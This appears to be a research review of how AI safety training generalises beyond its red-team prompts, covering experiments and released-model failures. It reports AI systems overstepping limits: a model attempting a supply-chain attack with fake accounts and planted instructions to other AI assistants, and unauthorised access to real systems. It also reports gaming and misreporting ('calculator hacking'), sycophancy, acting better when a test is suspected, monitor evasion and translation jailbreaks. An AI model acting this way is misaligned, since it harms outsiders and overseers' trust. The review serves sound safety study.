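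The researchers wanted cases where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be good enough, and each conversation had its own marking criteria. In a health example, a user is about to publish a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. In a good answer, the model withdraws the claim. In an engineering example, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for visitors arriving in 50 minutes. This would mean updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working.

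These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mix. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of deception, cheating, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

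Some of the improvement carried over to new formats and tactics. The trait-trained model deceived less in a test that involved tools, even though the researchers hadn't rewarded good behaviour during tool use. It was also harder to prompt into giving bad advice. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336.

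### Leaving a domain out

The training data covered 12 domains, so some of these gains might come from overlap between training and tests. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model, for which the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, with rewards for beneficial behaviour. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. Fourteen of the gains and one loss were significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) wrote in a blog post that this finding initially surprised them and partly inspired the project.

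The table gives four of the results. Higher scores are better, and the last column shows the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that training closed.

| Test | Baseline | Health-only model | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Avoiding deception in private reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 17% |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | 72% |
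| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 23% (not significant) |

If the choice of red-team prompts strictly limited what training can fix, every figure in the last column would be near zero. On three of the four tests, more than two-thirds of the shortfall remained. In the formula for residual failure, g was above zero but not close to 1.

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment and removed all health and science conversations from the trait data. The model trained on all 12 domains had beaten the baseline on 9 of 10 health and mental-health tests, 7 of them significantly. The model trained without health or science made similar gains, but the paper shows its scores only in a chart of four tests, without exact figures.

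### What the averages hide

Results did not improve on nine of the 53 tests, and on three of those they got significantly worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the three, so a developer can't tell whether the losses were in trivial or serious areas.

Gains were weak in some other tests. In a test of deceptive tool use, the rate of misconduct fell only from 91.3% to 67.8%. On one measure of cheating at impossible coding tasks, the rate hardly changed (49.7% for the baseline, 47.3% after trait training).

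Some of the improvement came from refusing more. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusing is sometimes the right response in such tests, but it doesn't show that the model became more honest when it did answer. When the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, though two of the 20 showed almost no difference. It scored 0.610 for avoiding deception in private reasoning, compared with 0.613 for the baseline, and 0.551 on a test of scheming, compared with 0.549.

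Gains were also smaller on data from real use. Sixteen of the 53 tests drew on user traffic. The model improved on 14 of them, but its average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may contain fewer failures to correct, or the model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

The experiments also held out domains but not traits. A health conversation that rewards a model for admitting a mistake and a programming test that penalises faked results may both depend on honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and include such shared tendencies in their explanation. A harder test would train on every trait except honesty and check whether the model still became more honest.

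Finally, the conversations alone did not produce the gains. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of 10 tests, while the model with trait-based rewards improved significantly on 7. In critique-and-revise training, the principles and the critic take the place of the rewards used here.

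### One topic in a critique-and-revise pipeline

Reinforcement learning and critique-and-revise training could differ in how they spread corrections to other domains, so Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They collected answers to seed prompts from a helpful-only version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. A much larger model criticised and rewrote the answers under a constitution, and they trained the small model on the rewrites. This is the supervised half of Anthropic's 2022 method, except that the critic is a separate model.

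Every training set had 500 examples for helpfulness and 500 for safety. The safety prompts covered a broad mixture of topics in one version, only harassment in another, and only illegal acts in a third. The researchers removed any harassment prompt that also involved weapons, and any illegal-acts prompt that also involved misinformation, to reserve weapons and misinformation for testing. They repeated this with four constitutions, based respectively on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and obedience to humans.

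The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 240 requests from a standard test, averaged over the four constitutions.

| Topic of the request | Before training | Harassment prompts only | Illegal-acts prompts only | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 39.3% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Cybercrime | 89.2% | 32.5% | 15.4% | 12.4% |
| Harassment | 85.7% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
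| Illegal acts | 93.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| All 240 requests | 92.1% | 24.8% | 13.1% | 8.6% |

Training on harassment alone corrected about 60% of the failures on chemical and biological requests, and training on illegal acts alone corrected about 77% of those on misinformation, so the choice of prompts is far from a strict limit on what training can fix. However, mixed prompts corrected about 90% in both cases with the same number of examples. The narrow collections therefore left roughly four times as many failures on chemical and biological requests and twice as many on misinformation.

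The choice of prompts also affected which constitution worked best. With mixed prompts, the virtue-ethics models were the safest, failing on 4.4% of requests. When all the prompts were about harassment, the consequentialist models were the safest, failing on 18.5% compared with 22.0% for virtue ethics. A developer who compares constitutions using a broad collection of prompts may therefore pick one that generalizes less well to topics the collection missed.

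All the test requests came from users who wanted something harmful, so the experiment tests whether the effects of training carry over between topics, but not whether they carry over from chat to an agent's own misconduct. It also used only one small model, and the judge counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

### Shared traits

One explanation for the spread is that a model's behaviour depends on general traits. Del Pinal and colleagues favour a version called the persona selection model. On this view, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and later training selects and adjusts one of them. If a model learns to answer harassment requests as a principled character would, it may answer questions about weapons in the same way.

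The researchers asked the models whether they would endorse various ethical statements. Before training, the model's answers agreed with duty-based ethics 63% of the time and with utilitarianism 61%. After training on harassment prompts under the duty-based constitution, the rates were 96% and 35%. Under the consequentialist constitution, they were 32% and 84%. The models had therefore learned more from the rewrites than how to refuse harassment. However, the duty-based model's answers repeated phrases from its constitution about people's "inviolable moral standing", so some of the change may be only in vocabulary.

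Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for shared traits by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. If one trait determined all the scores, a model that did well on one test would do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, where 1 is a perfect match. That is weak, though more than chance would produce, and it fell to 0.063 when they removed the effect of general ability. The tests seem to have something in common, but most of what they measure varies separately.

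Research on bad behaviour also suggests that training in one domain has a limited effect on others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code, and gave them 822 unrelated chat prompts. They had already used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the training examples. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. This correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

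Misconduct also fell, by an average of 52.5%, when the researchers changed the format of the examples but kept the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. They found no such link with distance when they simply told a model to be evil, and concluded that fine-tuning doesn't just switch on a general evil persona.

In Del Pinal's results, training on harassment corrected about 93% of failures on harassment, 82% on illegal acts and 60% on chemical and biological requests. This is consistent with good behaviour weakening in the same way as the test domain gets further from the training domain, but nobody has shown that it does.

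### Shared weights

Correction might also spread because harmful answers of different kinds depend on the same parts of the model. In April 2026, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types*, tested this by deleting some of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each weight w contributed to them. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, setting w to zero changes L by roughly

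−w × ∂L/∂w

A large positive change means the harmful answer becomes much less likely without that weight. The researchers set such weights to zero unless they were also important for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

They then chose weights using one type of harm and tested the model on another. For example, before choosing weights for malware and testing on privacy violations, they removed prompts about malware that steals personal data. Deleting the weights for one type of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of almost every other type, even when the researchers had disabled the model's ability to refuse and started the harmful answer for it. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but almost not at all with those for trivia questions. The deletions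 also made the models follow instructions less well and refuse more harmless questions, including some about personal finance.

If different kinds of harm depend on the same weights, training on one kind could affect the others. But this experiment deleted weights instead of training the model on better answers, so it doesn't show that training on one kind of harm changes the shared weights. Orgad and colleagues also say that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights would not work.

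In their comparison of successive training stages in Olmo 3, deleting the weights after supervised fine-tuning reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse, and the effect disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. The deletions impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers, beyond making it refuse, only after the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer better answers to worse ones. Critique-and-revise training, the supervised half of the 2022 method, may likewise leave most of the mechanism that produces harmful answers in place.

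The mechanism also doesn't seem to cover every kind of misconduct. Deleting the weights for harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment, which depended on a different set of weights. This fits the experiments on agents, where good conduct in chat often failed to carry over. The emergent-misalignment weights had a similar effect across three training sets, but all three consisted of bad advice about medicine, sport or finance. Li, Dai and colleagues found that models trained on bad medical and financial advice changed internally in similar ways, while models trained on insecure code changed quite differently. The emergent-misalignment weights that Orgad and colleagues found may therefore be common to models trained on bad advice, but not to models trained on other kinds of bad behaviour.

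### The same examples, different lessons

How far correction spreads depends on more than the training examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) describes an Anthropic method of training a pretrained model on synthetic documents about its intended values before fine-tuning it on chats.

In the first demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on identical chats expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. After the chat training, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. The chats were consistent with both explanations, and the documents determined which one each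 copy applied to other topics.

The researchers then tried the method on misconduct by agents, using a test much like Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The fine-tuning data consisted of single-turn chats without tools.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

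Training on documents and chats together reduced misconduct far more than training on either alone. Adding the documents also let Qwen2.5 reach the same level of misconduct with about one-fortieth as many chats. But the advantage may not last with large amounts of data. With as many as 80,000 chats, training Qwen3 on chats with written reasoning matched the combined training, and both brought misconduct close to zero.

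So g isn't fixed by the seed prompts, since the same chats can correct few failures or many. But the documents in this experiment were about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, the same motives that the test puts under pressure. The chats didn't have to resemble the test because the documents had already explained how to interpret such situations. A developer who uses this method still has to anticipate the problem, but can describe it in general terms instead of writing prompts for every form it might take.

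The wording of the values matters too. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time with the five rules alone, 12% with the added rules and 2% with the explanations.

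### Whether to broaden the training set

These results support using broader prompt collections. Breadth can help without adding prompts, since Del Pinal and colleagues got better results from 500 mixed prompts than from 500 on one topic. Broader training needn't make the model less capable either. OpenAI's trait-trained model matched or beat the baseline on every test of ability, and the score on a difficult programming test rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

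A developer can broaden a collection of red-team prompts by adding new kinds of decision, such as whether an agent should accept being shut down, or by putting familiar decisions in new settings. New settings make the model less likely to tie good behaviour to irrelevant details, such as the length of the prompt or the absence of tools. Even a small share of such examples could help if the corrected behaviour carries over to other situations.

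It is hard to know which differences between prompts affect the model's behavior. Li, Dai and colleagues' measure of distance helps somewhat, because a developer could calculate it before training and add prompts in the most distant areas. But it worked only for differences in subject. When they paraphrased a question or added a few random tokens, the answers could become much more or less harmful, and distance predicted almost none of the change. It would therefore be a poor guide to which tactics are missing from the training prompts.

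A developer can also estimate spread by leaving a known topic out of training, as Del Pinal and colleagues did, and repeating this for each topic on a list. The estimate for an unlisted topic would still be uncertain. In the four tests of OpenAI's health-only model, training removed between 17% and 72% of the shortfall, and the average of 36% would be a poor prediction for any one of them.

The objection is strongest for the situations that matter most, such as when a highly capable agent has a real opportunity to disable human oversight. No developer can safely create that situation for a test, and a capable model may recognise an imitation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did after training on similar scenarios. If developers keep the imitations out of training, they can still use them as tests, but then only generalisation from other training can correct the most serious failures. Splitting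 the scenarios between training and testing helps only in part, because neither half contains the situations their writers failed to imagine.

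## Failures seen after release

When a released model misbehaves, its training failed to correct that behaviour, but the failure alone doesn't show why. Developers seldom publish their seed prompts, so outsiders usually can't check whether training included a similar situation. They also see few of the failures. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally have no access to real conversations, although these are often the most informative evidence about how a model behaves.

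The claim that a gap in the red-team prompts caused these failures is an inference from the pattern of failures. The released models discussed here also went through their developers' full mixture of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about critique-and-revise training.

### Telling a gap from other causes

Three signs suggest that failures seen after release come from gaps in the red-team prompts. The failures cluster in areas with little training data, such as a neglected language or format. The model classifies the behaviour as harmful when asked about it separately, so a critic able to make the same judgement could probably have corrected it if a red-team prompt had elicited it. The failures also become less common after developers add similar cases to training.

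Each sign that a failure came from gaps in the red-team prompts has other possible causes. A model that has read little Yoruba probably had little safety training in Yoruba, but it also understands the language less well. A model can recognise a harm and still cause it because training strongly rewarded the behaviour. Adding the missing cases to the prompts comes closest to an experiment, but developers usually change the rewards or the example answers at the same time, so any improvement may have come from those changes.

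The three main rival explanations are that the reward favours the bad behaviour, that the critic misses the harm, and that the model has competing objectives, as when a harmful action helps it finish its task. The table shows what one would expect if each were the only cause.

| Explanation | Where failures cluster | The model's judgement when asked separately | Effect of adding similar prompts |
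|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prompts | Where training data was thin | Usually correct | Failures fall |
| Poor reward | Where the reward favours the behaviour, even with many prompts | Can be correct | Little improvement until the reward changes |
| Critic misses the harm | Where the critic's knowledge or rules are weak | Often wrong, if the critic is the same model | Little improvement, or more failures |
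| Competing objectives | Where causing harm helps with another goal | Usually correct | Failures fall only partly |

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

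OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy mainly to the training rewards. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

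The remedy fits that account, since OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the model and did not need new training prompts. With the faulty reward in place, more prompts about personal decisions might have made the problem worse by giving the model more chances to earn a reward for flattery.

OpenAI found that none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. A sycophantic model harms users who have asked for nothing harmful, a case that red-team prompts also tend to leave out.

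A small user trial didn't reveal the problem because the users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Training prompts about such advice may therefore have been scarce too, but a shortage of prompts would not explain why this update made the model so much worse.

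### Long conversations

The evidence for a coverage gap is stronger for long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that broke its safety rules.

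The model could evidently recognise the danger, since it responded well at first. Its failures occurred in long conversations, which are often scarce in safety data. Most of Anthropic's crowdworker conversations from 2022, for example, were short. OpenAI did not say how long the conversations in its own safety data were, so it is a guess that long ones were scarce there too.

Competing objectives could produce the same pattern. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so it has trouble changing direction once it has started to go wrong. If ChatGPT does the same, consistency would conflict with safety in a long conversation, and training on more red-team prompts may only partly resolve the conflict.

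Some failures came from the classifier that ChatGPT also uses to block harmful content. OpenAI found that it sometimes rated content as less serious than it was. New seed prompts for the chat model would not correct the classifier's errors.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported large improvements. The company had built a new test from long conversations based on real situations, selecting conversations in which a model was especially likely to fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

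Three other measures covered self-harm and suicide without singling out long conversations:

| Measure | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically | 91% of responses met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | An estimated 65% fewer responses fell short than with the August version |
| 630 responses to difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |

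The automatic grades imply that failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, close to the estimate for real traffic. However, OpenAI had also expanded access to hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Clinicians had also written ideal responses for the company. The results show that the whole effort worked, but not how much the new training cases contributed.

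In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI reported a further update, in which it trained the model to use earlier warning signs when judging a later request. In tests with long conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many failures remain.

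The same update addressed a problem that better coverage alone could not solve. A user may show signs of harmful intent in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in another, and no amount of training lets a model connect the two if it is given only the second chat. OpenAI now has a separate model write short, temporary notes about serious warning signs, and has trained ChatGPT to use them. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across separate chats improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm.

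### Other languages

Outsiders have been able to follow the language gap for several years because they can test a released model in many languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the share of prompts that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Translating them into languages with more training text had much less effect.

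A shortage of safety data may not be the only reason for failures in low-resource languages. *LSR* (2026), a study of West African languages, cites earlier work in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but by only 20% in low-resource ones, perhaps because the models understood the low-resource languages less well.

By 2026 the gap between languages had largely closed for leading models on MultiJail, an older, standard multilingual test. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 responses in ten languages. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within 1% of the rate in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese.

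*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models with the same prompts and collected 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Larger gaps, which an average over all topics would hide, remained for some combinations of topic and language, especially requests about theft, weapons and other physical harms in lower-resource languages.

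The improvement would fit with developers having filled a gap in their multilingual data, but the researchers had no access to that data. Newer models also understand more languages, so safety training in English may now carry over to more of them without any new prompts.

Safety gaps remain in smaller models and less common languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English but gave 35 to the 375 translated prompts (9.3%). By the rule of three, its true failure rate in English could still be as high as 4%. The evidence is also rough because software translated the prompts, a small model judged the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the unsafe answers in Yoruba.

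*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured activity associated with refusal inside models. For most pairs of model and language, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that English prompts did. Literal translations and versions adapted to local culture had very similar internal representations, which the paper takes as a sign that the models encode the meaning without connecting it to refusal. However, the similarity shows only that a model treats the two versions alike, not that it recognises either as harmful.

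Translating a collection of English prompts is the easiest way to fill a language gap, but the translation keeps the original's topics and can miss harms specific to one country. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the data for multilingual guard models, which screen prompts and answers, relies heavily on machine-translated English. According to *LSR*, organisations already use frontier models for health, legal and government work in Nigeria and Ghana, without safety tests in the languages those services use.

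### An attack on a real software project

The most striking case of a model acting against its own stated judgement occurred in a test rather than in ordinary use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time, and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the challenge that affected real people and organisations.

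In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software to reach its users. It submitted malicious code to an unrelated project, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the earlier part of its transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed its misleading wording and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person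 with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation directly.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's responses more often than not described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section prohibiting the attack, it continued in 3 of 25. A direct prohibition therefore worked much better than facts that left the model to draw its own conclusion.

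Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued when they said that attacking would harm someone. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were the models that showed clear mismatches.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. One possible explanation is that such tasks were rare in its safety training. Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4, whose safety data consisted almost entirely of chats, makes this plausible. But Järviniemi and colleagues didn't have the details of Mythos 5's training, so any link to missing prompts is an inference.

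The researchers also consider a poor reward as a possible cause. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models were merely unprepared, some mistakes would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported it. In that case, new prompts would help only if the grader also penalised harmful shortcuts.

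A critic might have missed the problem too. As Mythos 5 continued the task, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, and a critic reading the transcript might have accepted that excuse. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning had justified it. A seed prompt can therefore draw out an attack without leading to a correction.

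Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often six of the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often their private reasoning included the claim that the results of their actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called the results fabricated |
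|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 may not have come from adding similar cases to training. The researchers did not know what Anthropic had changed, and the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A score of zero can also mislead. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

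### From observed failures to new prompts

A developer who isn't sure what caused a failure can still add similar situations to the next round of training. ReSI does this with attacks from automated attackers. Companies with many users can also search real conversations, which include situations that nobody on a red team thought to write.

Anthropic documented one such project in April 2026. It sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Another classifier labeled 9% of these sycophantic. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, but relationships came up far more often. On Anthropic's figures, about 1,100 of the sycophantic conversations, or around a third, were about relationships.

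The researchers found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate, so most of the difference between topics must come from something else, perhaps from users giving only their own side of a dispute.

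Anthropic turned the patterns into synthetic scenarios instead of training on the users' own messages. In some scenarios the user criticises Claude's first assessment, and in others the user supplies a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the constitution. This method is closer to the reinforcement-learning half of Constitutional AI than to critique and revision, but the scenarios could serve as seed prompts for either.

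The researchers tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue from the earlier model's answers as if they were its own. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in the other areas of personal guidance, although the new scenarios were about relationships.

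That wider improvement suggests that the correction spread, but Anthropic makes no causal claim because many other things changed between the models. Testing on conversations where older models failed may also favour a newer model, whose weaknesses could be different. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of Opus 4.7, one with the new scenarios and one without, and test both on a fresh random sample.

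Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI also uses real conversations in simulations to look for failures before release. They found in retrospect that their audit would have caught "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as though it had searched for the answer. OpenAI now uses these simulations in its safety reviews.

The frequency of a known failure was still hard to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A developer who used the estimate to choose which failures needed new prompts would have given this one too little attention.

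Tests based on real conversations are also harder to distinguish from real use. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulations based on real conversations was much closer to the rate for real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved well just because it suspected a test, which a model is less likely to do in these simulations.

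Outside researchers can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they include few of the newer uses that outsiders might most want to check.

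### What real conversations miss

Even very large samples often miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Developers can deliberately sample riskier conversations, but only if they have some idea of what makes a conversation risky.

Rare failures are also hard to find within a sample. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious failure, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would find 90 of the 100 failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI faces this problem when detecting suicidal thinking, which it estimates appears in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, so it supplements real traffic with tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

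Other failures go unreported. Users who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain about it, and GPT-4o's users gave flattering responses good ratings. Anthropic's test conversations came only from people who had pressed the feedback button. OpenAI's simulations left out temporary chats and chats from users who had not let the company use their data to improve its models. If people behave differently in those chats, the resulting prompts will not reflect it.

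Developers also miss failures that are already in their records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Even that scan depended on automated filters and on Claude recognising the misconduct.

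Finally, past conversations can't show how people will use abilities that a model does not yet have. Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not hold when a new model gains substantially different ways to act. When a developer first gives a model control of a new tool, someone has to write the first prompts by imagining what could go wrong.
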